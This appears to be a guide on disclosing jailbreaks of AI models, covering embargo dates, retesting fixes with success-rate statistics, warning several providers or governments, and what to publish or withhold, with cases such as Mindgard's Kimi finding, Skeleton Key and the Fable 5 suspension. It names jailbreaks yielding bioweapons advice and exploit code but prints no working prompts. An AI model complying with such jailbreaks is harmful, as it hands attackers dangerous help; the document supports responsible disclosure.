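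Whatever form she uses, the finder should record the model's exact name, the product she reached it through, the settings, the time of each attempt, and how many attempts succeeded out of how many. She should keep a copy of what she sent and note the channel. If she has signed nothing, she can add:

"I plan to publish on 1 May, 60 days after this report, or earlier if we both find that the fix works. If you need longer, please tell me by 17 April what you are changing and when you expect to finish."

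An acknowledgement counts only if it shows that a person has read the report. The finder should record who replied, the date and the reference number. She should save an automated reply as evidence that her message arrived, but otherwise proceed as if nobody had answered.

Silence shouldn't extend the deadline, because a provider could then postpone publication indefinitely by not replying. Suppose the student wrote to the rival provider on 20 April. She could send a reminder on 27 April and try a second address or a named employee soon after. On 20 May, 30 days after her report, she would reach the point at which Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of CERT/CC, although the Stanford group proposed a coordination centre for AI flaws. On 19 June, after 60 days, she could publish, and her disclosure statement would list each attempt to reach the company.

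In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard found that two of the Kimi models made by Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, would give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays a BBC report, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment that month, and then began an internal review.

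Mindgard waited 47 days before publishing, less than either Transluce or Anthropic would normally allow. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, defended the decision by saying that the firm had warned Moonshot and was not revealing essential details of the method, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Both points are fair, and Kimi's parameters are public, so a longer wait could not have protected copies that people had already downloaded. But two emails are a modest effort for a finding about biological weapons. Moonshot answered a journalist after leaving the emails unanswered, so Mindgard might have got a reply sooner by trying other routes in August.

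The provider then tries to reproduce the jailbreak, and may report that it can't. Neither side is necessarily wrong. If a technique succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, a provider that tries it three times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time. The chance of ten failures in a row is under 3 per cent, so after that many the finder should look for another explanation, such as a different version of the model or a classifier that runs in one product and not in another. She should ask how many attempts the provider made, and on which model version and product, and record the answer.

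If the provider reproduces the jailbreak but considers it unimportant, the finder should ask for its reasons in writing and reconsider her own severity rating. Anthropic, for example, generally defers to a maintainer's view of severity. She doesn't have to postpone publication while they argue, because a provider that thinks the finding is harmless has little reason to object to the date. If it asks for months of silence, it is treating the finding as serious, whatever rating it gives. If they still disagree about severity when the agreed date arrives, she can report both ratings.

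When the provider announces a fix, the finder should record the date, the kind of change, and the models and products it covers. She should consider a request for more time if the provider can say what it is changing and when it will finish. She should put any extension in writing with a new date, and 14 days is a reasonable length. A second extension needs a better reason than the first, such as a failed retest that revealed a problem the provider is already working on. She should refuse one if the provider has no plan, or if attackers have started using the technique.

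### Whether the fix works

The finder should test the fix herself rather than rely on the provider's announcement. She should first confirm that she still has permission to test, and ask whether the provider treats her account differently from others, because extra blocks on a flagged account could make a weak fix look strong. She should then repeat the trials she ran before she reported the jailbreak, with the same settings and the same rule for counting a success, so that she can compare the two success rates.

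Suppose a fix blocks 99 per cent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

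Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Both this and Mindgard's finding can be true, because a model can refuse nearly every request and still comply when an attacker keeps trying.

The formula also shows how much a clean retest proves. Suppose all *n* attempts fail. The finder can work out how high *p* could be before a run of failures that long became unlikely, with a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

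*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 retests all fail, the finder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. If she stops after 20 failures, she can only say that it is below about 14 per cent.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Failures in a row needed to rule out a rate this high, with 95 per cent confidence |
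|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain | About 60 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |

The student tried the fixed model 20 times and succeeded once. Her best estimate of the success rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so she can't tell whether the classifier has nearly solved the problem or barely reduced it. If she ran 300 attempts and four succeeded, her estimate would be 1.3 per cent, with a plausible range from about 0.4 to 3.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success.

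Whether that is good enough depends on what an attacker gains from one success and how many attempts the provider allows. If the provider notices 20 suspicious prompts and closes the account, attackers with a 1.3 per cent success rate will lose a lot of accounts. If a program can send thousands of prompts unnoticed, the jailbreak still works for anyone patient. The provider knows which case is closer to the truth, so the finder should ask. She should then send it the results and offer a short extension, unless the remaining danger is slight. If the jailbreak gives help with biological weapons, even a success rate of one in a thousand may be too high to publish anything that helps people repeat it.

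These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A finder who sends one prompt 300 times learns about that prompt but very little about the technique. The provider may have trained its classifier on the examples in her report, so that it recognises those words but misses a paraphrase. Software maintainers also make fixes that are too narrow. After the security researcher Luke Jahnke published an attack on the programming language Ruby, maintainers removed enough components to break that attack, and he built a new one from those that remained, according to PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026).

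A finder can detect this by sending the provider a representative sample of her prompts and keeping the rest for the retest. Transluce reserves the right to do so. SecureBio, which assesses models and also follows AEF-1, keeps some of its test tasks private to protect the integrity of its results. If the prompts that the student sent now fail in all 150 attempts, but those she kept back succeed in nine of 150 (6 per cent), the provider has blocked her examples but not her technique. A provider with fewer examples may take longer to build a good fix, so she should hand over the remaining prompts once the retest is finished, unless she needs them for another round.

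An author should use the word "fixed" sparingly, because it suggests that the fix is permanent and complete, and a retest can't show either. It is better to report the retest results, for example, "On 28 April, four of 300 attempts on this model succeeded, compared with 180 of 300 before the change." Readers can then decide whether the jailbreak counts as fixed, and other researchers can repeat the test.

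The result also applies only to the model the finder tested. A provider may attach a classifier to one product but not another, or retrain one model and leave an older one on sale. A newer model goes through its own training, which may not include the examples that taught its predecessor to refuse. The finder should therefore run a smaller retest shortly before publication on every version the provider still offers, and another when the provider releases a major new model. If an old technique works again, she should report it to the provider as a new finding, even if her paper is already out.

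### An embargo of exactly 90 days

Before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues waited exactly as long as is customary for software flaws. They had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages of its training data, some of which contained personal details. This was an attack on privacy and not a jailbreak in the usual sense, but OpenAI faced the same problem of changing a hosted model before the method became public.

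| Date | What happened | Days from the report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | The researchers discovered the flaw | −50 |
| 30 August 2023 | They told OpenAI | 0 |
| 28 November 2023 | They published the paper | 90 |

They counted the 90 days from the report, so 140 days passed between discovery and publication. They may have needed some of the first 50 days to confirm that the passages came from the training data, which they did by searching for the same text in a large collection of web pages. But OpenAI could not work on a fix during those 50 days because it didn't know about the flaw. Someone with a dangerous jailbreak should report it once she can reproduce it, and finish her analysis during the embargo.

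The researchers' disclosure statement gives the dates of discovery and report and the length of the wait, but no date for a fix. Readers can therefore check that OpenAI had 90 days to respond, but cannot tell what it did in that time. In a post that accompanied the paper, the researchers distinguished between blocking their method and removing the underlying weakness. A company can teach a model to refuse the kind of request they used, but the model still contains the memorised text, and another method may extract it. OpenAI had had a fair chance to respond by the end of the embargo, but the researchers did not present the embargo's end as proof that the problem was gone.

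Someone who follows their example should add the provider's announcement of a fix and her own retest, with its result, to the timeline. She and the provider should agree in writing on the publication date and on what would bring it forward, such as a leak or another group's paper, so that nobody has to negotiate in a hurry. She shouldn't shorten the embargo to meet a conference deadline. A few days before publication, she should send the provider the final text so that it can correct factual errors. She needs the provider's approval only if she has signed an agreement that requires it.

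### A technique its finder called nearly unpatchable

Some jailbreaks may never get a good fix, and a deadline that assumes one is little help for them. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator decided to withhold a technique that he called nearly unpatchable. He had been much more open about Fable 5, publishing what he described as its system prompt, VPN Central reported. In June, Anthropic had disputed his claim to have jailbroken that model.

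Pliny also raised the subject of model bans, and he had reason to so soon after the order against Fable 5. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, just as Washington lifted its restrictions on access to that model. A finder could reasonably fear that officials would respond to a dramatic publication by withdrawing a model that many people used. That fear is a better reason to describe a finding carefully than to say nothing, because officials can also overreact to rumours that nobody can check.

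Since his decision, there seems to have been no public account of the technique, no announced fix and no independent test of whether it deserved the description. In October 2026 a journalist jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in a long conversation and obtained an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the plan in general terms. The incident shows that an older Claude model could still be jailbroken months after the release of Fable 5, but nothing connects it with Pliny's technique.

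If the technique is as good as he said, withholding it probably prevented some misuse, at least until someone else finds it. But a claim without evidence also has drawbacks. Providers can't prepare unless he has told them privately. Readers can't tell a real discovery from a boast. And attackers who believe him may be encouraged to search for the technique.

The security firm Paradigm Shift made the opposite choice in June 2026. It had found a flaw that no update can repair, because the faulty code is built permanently into two generations of iPhone chips. The firm coordinated publication with Apple, then released the details and complete working code, according to Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026). Waiting longer for a repair would have been pointless. The attack works through the phone's USB port, so owners can protect themselves by keeping hold of their phones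 or replacing them. People have no comparable way to protect themselves from a criminal using a jailbroken model, so the case doesn't support publishing an unfixable jailbreak in full.

Transluce's policy doesn't clearly cover a jailbreak that has no feasible fix. It lists a universal jailbreak as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. Without one, the 60-day limit arguably doesn't apply, and Transluce could use its exception for information that would do more harm than good. That exception lets it withhold dangerous details, but the policy otherwise favours telling the public that a flaw exists.

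A finder in Pliny's position could do the same. She would report the technique to the provider privately, ask an outside expert to confirm that it works, and after 60 or 90 days publish a short notice with the date of her report, the models affected and the general kind of harm. She would withhold the details and review that decision regularly, perhaps every 90 days, instead of setting a date to publish them. At each review she would retest the technique on current models, ask the provider what has changed, and check whether anyone else has described the technique. "Nearly unpatchable" is a prediction about what providers can do, and a new classifier or a differently trained model may prove it wrong within months.

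## When several providers or a government must be told

An embargo agreed with one provider protects only that provider's users. Suppose the student in the invented case had found that her technique worked on four companies' models. If she published after only the first company had fixed the flaw, readers could still use the technique on the other three. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that even a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products and services built on the same technology.

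A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one provider can't count on that provider to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly had the same weakness.

### Working out who is affected

To find out which providers to warn, a researcher can try a few of the least dangerous requests on each company's current model, if its terms allow that. She needs only enough recorded successes to show that the technique works on each model, not a precise success rate. She can also write to a provider whose model she hasn't tested, as Carlini and colleagues did when they told several services about their model-stealing attack in case a variant worked there.

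A researcher's report should state which model she tested and how she accessed it, even though most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version and the access route, because people use a model like Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products.

A researcher should do this testing before reporting to anyone. The student told the first company in March and the rival on 20 April, so her 60 days with the rival end on 19 June, long after the first company's fix. If she had told both on 2 March, the 60 days would have ended on 1 May, seven weeks earlier. A researcher who has signed an NDA needs consent before warning anyone else, which is another reason to ask early.

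### Separate reports, a coordinator or a shared date

The simplest course for a researcher is to write to each provider separately. She controls what each one learns and can send evidence about its own model. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The providers may also want different publication dates. If one asks for two weeks, another asks for 90 days and a third never replies, publishing on the earliest date exposes the others, while waiting for the last lets the slowest provider set the date.

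She can instead give the report to a coordinator, an outside body that contacts every affected company. A coordinator has contacts that a student lacks, and companies may take a coordinator more seriously. But it may decline the case or have its own rules about when to publish, and it usually writes its own public notice, so she gives up some control over timing and content.

With either method, she can set one embargo date for everyone. Waiting until every provider has a fix could delay publication. If each of four providers independently has an 80 per cent chance of fixing the jailbreak within 60 days, the chance that all four do so is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, so she would probably have to wait longer. A fixed date avoids this delay, though some users may still be exposed when it arrives.

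A shared embargo also lets more people know the technique. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent with four recipients and 22 per cent with twelve. One company might also announce its fix early and draw attackers' attention to the other companies. The researcher should therefore tell only those who can do something about the problem, and agree with them at the start that if the technique leaks, she will warn every recipient the same day and bring the publication date forward.

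A fixed date of 60 days for all seems the best default. If one provider still has no fix by then, she can publish a version that leaves out whatever would help someone attack that provider's model. Each report could include this passage:

"I am sending this report today to every company whose model I know is affected. I plan to publish on 1 May. If the technique becomes public before then, I will tell you the same day. Please let me know if you pass this report to anyone outside your company."

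The passage doesn't name the other companies. A provider rarely needs to know which competitors have the same unfixed weakness, and it is up to those competitors whether to share that.

### Two providers that warned their competitors

Providers also find jailbreaks that work on competitors' models. Anthropic argued early on that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them (Anthropic). It followed this advice in April 2024, when it published research on a technique that worked on its own models and other companies'. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that the company had briefed other AI developers in advance and added mitigations to its own systems.

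Microsoft did much the same two months later with a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) reports that Microsoft told the other affected companies before it published the details. Microsoft also updated its own products. It acknowledged that it had already covered the technique briefly, under another name, in a talk at its Build conference. A talk is publication too, so anyone who plans to present a jailbreak should warn the affected companies before the talk, not just before the written version.

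In both cases a company gave up a possible advantage over its rivals, since it could have fixed its own product and published while theirs were still vulnerable. But a warning doesn't prove that the recipients fixed anything. Anthropic's sentence about its briefing gives no names or dates, so readers can't tell how long the others had to respond. An independent finder should give the date of each warning, because readers have less reason to trust that she reached the right people.

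### What happened when CERT/CC coordinated

CERT/CC works mainly on software flaws but has also handled some jailbreaks. According to SC Media, Dave Kuszmar discovered a ChatGPT jailbreak in November 2024 and turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC told OpenAI on 16 December and published a notice on 30 January 2025, after its standard 45-day period for software.

That notice, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), reports that the centre reproduced the jailbreak several times and that OpenAI then mitigated it. It also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking the finder. Kuszmar had made no progress on his own, so CERT/CC's involvement seems to have helped, though it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to the centre's reputation or to the approaching publication date.

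Three months later CERT/CC had a harder case, in which Kuszmar and another finder, Jacob Liddle, had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' products with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC published a notice covering both reports, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, on 25 April 2025. The notice records when CERT/CC told each company.

| Company | When CERT/CC told it | Days until publication | Statement from the company |
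|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

X had a third as much time as OpenAI. CERT/CC may have learned late that X's model was affected, or may have had trouble finding a contact. But a fixed date is fair only if everyone hears at about the same time. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't show when Microsoft heard.

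DeepSeek, the only company with a statement on record, called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture and promised to keep improving its protection. CERT/CC writes elsewhere in the notice that various companies had provided statements and changed their services. Readers can't tell which companies made changes, or whose users were still exposed. A finder who works with a coordinator could fill this gap by retesting each company's model and publishing the results in her paper.

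CERT/CC judged each of the two jailbreaks low in severity on its own, but thought the danger greater because so many systems shared the weakness. It described both techniques in general terms. A general description of a software flaw usually leaves an attacker with a lot of work to do, but a jailbreak may be little more than a way of wording a request, so the same amount of detail can reveal much more. A finder should ask to see the coordinator's draft and object to any sentence that amounts to instructions.

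### One form for many recipients

Researchers have tried to make it easier to warn many providers at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers at a 2024 workshop called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better ways to share findings. The workshop led to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 other researchers. It proposes a standard report form and a coordination centre.

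MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre describing the situation then as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks on X, others told only one company about a technique that might affect many, and some kept quiet for fear of losing their accounts or facing prosecution. A standard form helps with the problem of telling only one company, but it does little about the fear, which depends on what providers promise not to do.

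Myers wrote in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the group planned a prototype website for reports and was discussing a trial of the coordination centre with possible partners. The group released the website as FLARE-AI in July 2026. It relies largely on existing bodies such as CERT/CC for coordination.

The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the material even as evidence can be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear.

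The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six answers. The optional fields cover matters such as how to reproduce the flaw, what evidence exists and whether the finder plans to publish. CERT/CC's form requires 13 answers, and one run by the research organisation MITRE has 53 fields. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about publication plans to decide what to handle first, but among the existing forms only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about them.

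With FLARE-AI, the finder can download the finished report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally. It preselects recipients that fit the description, and someone with an unfixed jailbreak should check that selection because some of the databases publish incidents. FLARE-AI's designers intend such databases to receive only public information, but it is safer to leave them out until the embargo ends.

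When FLARE-AI opened, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. It can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling them. Specialists there review each report and, if they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice, according to Carnegie Mellon University. For now, a finder might use FLARE-AI to write one report, send it to CERT/CC, and email the same file to each provider.

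The designers tested early versions of the form in the summer of 2025, when they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them used the prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier. They had trouble with ambiguous terms, questions without an "unknown" option, and file uploads with no space to explain the file, and the designers fixed these problems. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues list both questions as future work.

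Security researchers warned the designers that easier reporting could flood the system with near-identical reports whose prompts differ only slightly. Someone could also abuse a tool that sends messages to dozens of companies. Large providers can connect their systems to the tool more easily than small ones, so the companies with the fewest staff may benefit least.

### A clearinghouse and its critics

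Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement that lets them privately tell each other about jailbreaks. This helps an outside finder only if the company she told passes on her report. Even then, companies outside the Forum may not hear about it. She can ask her contact whether and when the company shared the technique through the Forum. Until she has a clear yes, she should assume that it hasn't.

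Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. A finder would pass an identity check and submit her jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it with outside specialists, then tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would help the companies share fixes, for example by hosting examples for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish under her own name, pay her from a fund that the companies contributed to, and publish figures on how long each company took.

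The clearinghouse would avoid most of the problems with separate reports, since every company would have the same evidence and the same date. It would also help finders whose reports go unanswered, because the public would see if a company ignored the clearinghouse. But the plan has several weaknesses.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, some of them unfixed, which would be very valuable to a thief. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing nothing centrally, but a body that grades jailbreaks and hosts training examples has to store them. The identity check would deter people who want to stay anonymous. The companies would pay the rewards and help write the grading rules, so they could press the clearinghouse to grade leniently. They would also have to agree to take part, and Google has already said it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks.

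CNAS proposes sending jailbreak reports to the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to the National Security Agency (NSA). The two agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and judge the severity. They would also share the information within the government and authorise publication in a way that limits the danger.

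Government testers could handle findings too sensitive for a private body, and companies would find it hard to ignore them. But a finder who used this process might need an agency's approval to publish, with no obvious way to appeal. The NSA also gathers intelligence, so it could have reasons to keep a working technique secret, and people outside the United States may not want to give the agency one. CNAS would need to set a time limit and let someone outside the two agencies review a refusal.

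Under both proposals, the government would learn of a jailbreak early, perhaps before anyone has determined how serious it is. In June 2026, officials learned of one that early and cut off all users' access to a model.

### How one report took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

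| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone |
| 14 June | 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the order |
| 26 June | The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
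| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw (Anthropic). Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says who gave the report to the government.

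The government's reasons are known mostly secondhand. Officials trusted their source and, according to CNAS, had heard that the jailbreak apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get those abilities. Researchers had got past the safeguards within three days of the release, and officials couldn't know how much further others would get. The government could lift a suspension later, but an attack on a bank or power grid would do lasting damage.

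Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government's letter had arrived at 5.21 pm and did not specify the security concern. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, but the company had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

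Anthropic concluded that the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no provider could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It suspended the models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality immediately.

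Two days later, 54 security professionals and companies sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to end the order and commit to handling AI risk openly and scientifically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. More than 100 people eventually signed. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they thought the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the jailbreak had only let people review code for security problems. Many signatories worked in cyber defence, so they knew the subject well but also had an interest in keeping the tool.

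Anthropic then tested the claim about other models in more detail and reported on 30 June that three less capable models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including some much weaker ones (Anthropic). On this evidence, the finding gave attackers little or nothing new, but the comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion.

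Anthropic still fixed the problem by working with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added the new safeguards (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

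Officials could say that the order produced better protection and a closer working relationship. Anthropic could reply that the new classifier blocks routine defensive work and that users lost the model for more than two weeks over something other models would also do. Anthropic has the better evidence about how serious the finding was. It is harder to judge whether the order was unreasonable on 12 June, because the public doesn't know what officials had read or what they had asked Anthropic to do first. But Anthropic said publicly that evening that other models could do the same, and government testers could probably have checked this within days.

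### Whom to tell first

The case strengthens the argument for telling the provider first. The provider can usually fix the problem without taking the model away from everyone, and it can check its own records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks (Anthropic). A finder who waits longer may report a conversation that the company can no longer look up. If the technique works on several models, she should tell all their providers on the same day, and also a coordinator if she doubts they will answer.

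A jailbreak report sent only to Anthropic may now reach the US government. When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards with them for testing. It also said it would join the vulnerability clearinghouse that a presidential order of 2 June set up within the government. A finder should therefore write her first report as if a busy official might read it. She can also ask Anthropic to tell her if it passes the report on, so that she can correct any misunderstandings.

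If attackers are already using the technique and people could die, a researcher should tell the provider and the government at the same time. If the jailbreak concerns chemical or biological weapons and the provider hasn't replied within a few days, she should seek the government's help without waiting the usual 30 days. If the provider is working on a fix and nobody seems to be using the technique, a separate report to the government adds little and could start a dispute before anyone has measured the danger.

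A technical body such as AISI or CAISI is a better choice than a minister's office, because its staff can repeat the test. The report should make clear how the result compares with what other public models do, and which steps a person carried out by hand. In the Fable 5 case, people disagreed about the severity largely because of these two points. For a finding of that kind, she might write:

"In 40 of 50 attempts, the technique made the model point out security flaws. Three other public models found the same flaws without the technique. I turned the results into working scripts by hand. I told the company on 3 August and plan to publish on 2 October."

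If an agency then asks the researcher to delay the paper, she should ask it to give its reasons and an end date in writing, as she would with a provider. She can decline a request, but if the agency claims the power to stop her, she should talk to a lawyer before she replies.

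## What to print and what to withhold

A finder who has agreed on a date and warned the companies that can act still has to decide what to publish. The student in the invented case has a draft containing success rates, working prompts and the chatbot's answers. These carry different risks, so she can decide on each one separately.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes tests of AI systems, faced the same choices when it compared how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically do. For each kind of harm, they asked how severe, widespread and lasting it would be, how skilled the likely attackers are, whether the content has any lawful purpose, and whether attackers mainly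 lack information or physical materials. Instructions could help attackers a lot if they lack knowledge, but add little if they mostly lack a rare material.

### The parts of a finding

| Part | Usual practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | Print it | Users, officials and researchers need to know, and attackers learn little |
| Models and dates tested | Print exact versions and dates | The result applies only to those versions |
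| Success rates | Print them with the number of attempts and the definition of success | Readers can judge how serious the finding is |
| General class of technique | Print a short description | Defenders need to know what kind of weakness to look for |
| Exact prompts | Disputed, and many recent authors withhold them | Others need them to repeat the test, but attackers can copy them |
| Code that generates prompts | Mixed, and cautious authors withhold it | It can produce new prompts after a provider blocks the old ones |
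| Harmful answers | Withhold them | They stay dangerous without the model |
| The defence | Print the kind of change and the retest result | Precise rules and thresholds would show attackers what the defence misses |

A published success rate means little unless the author explains how she counted successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and judged the answers in several ways. One class of attack succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when a program judged the answers by keywords, but in 2.7 per cent when a language model scored them using more careful instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

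An automated judge's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Let *s* be the true success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the judge misses, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The paper will then report a rate of about

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, and an automated judge misses 10 per cent of unsafe answers and classes 5 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. The reported success rate will be 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to class safe answers as unsafe. An author who withholds the answers should therefore have people check a sample of them and publish the judge's error rates.

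Detailed success rates can also help attackers, because they show which model to try for which purpose. MLCommons published an overall result for each model, but gave results for each kind of harm only as averages across all eight models. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish more detailed results for weapons of mass destruction. They expect to publish them eventually for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They are withholding those figures for now because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. An author who leaves out a figure should say whether it is too dangerous to print or too uncertain.

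Deciding how general to make the description of the technique is harder. The student could give her draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the prompts and ask him to rebuild the jailbreak from the text alone, using a mild request and a model he has permission to test. If he manages it in an afternoon, the draft contains most of what an attacker needs, even without the prompts. She can then cut the description, or accept that withholding the prompts will protect people less than she had hoped.

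### Why a fix matters more for prompts than for answers

A provider's fix doesn't make instructions that its model has already written any less accurate. Someone who reads correct directions for making a weapon can follow them without access to any model. Readers of the paper rarely need the directions, since a severity score and an expert's short assessment are enough. An author should therefore withhold dangerous answers permanently, which does little harm to research as long as someone independent can inspect them.

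Prompts lose much of their value to attackers once the fix works, which is a reason to print them. Other researchers can use them to repeat the experiment, test new defences and check whether a later model has the same weakness. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) released all 78 of the jailbreak prompts it studied. These came from real use, so people who wanted to misuse ChatGPT could probably find many of them already.

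Even after a fix, a prompt may still work on a rival's model, on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or, with small changes, on the fixed model. Maple and colleagues also withhold prompts to keep their test fair, since a model trained on published prompts may learn to refuse them without becoming safer in general.

Printing the prompts seems reasonable if the technique is already widely known, or if the fix also blocks variants the provider never saw and no other current model is vulnerable. The author should still remove any request that would be dangerous on another model. The student's technique works on a rival's unfixed model, so she should withhold her prompts.

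### What withholding costs, and some partial remedies

Readers who have neither the prompts nor the answers can't repeat the experiment or check that the successes were real, and people who build defences can't test them against the attack. Reviewers notice such omissions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of a paper that offered a collection of jailbreak attempts as its main contribution. The reviewer complained that the paper reported tests on biology questions but seemed to release only the more general data. The reviewer also wanted the failed attempts, which other people could use for training and analysis. Failures are often safer to release than successes, provided the author first checks that they don't work on other models.

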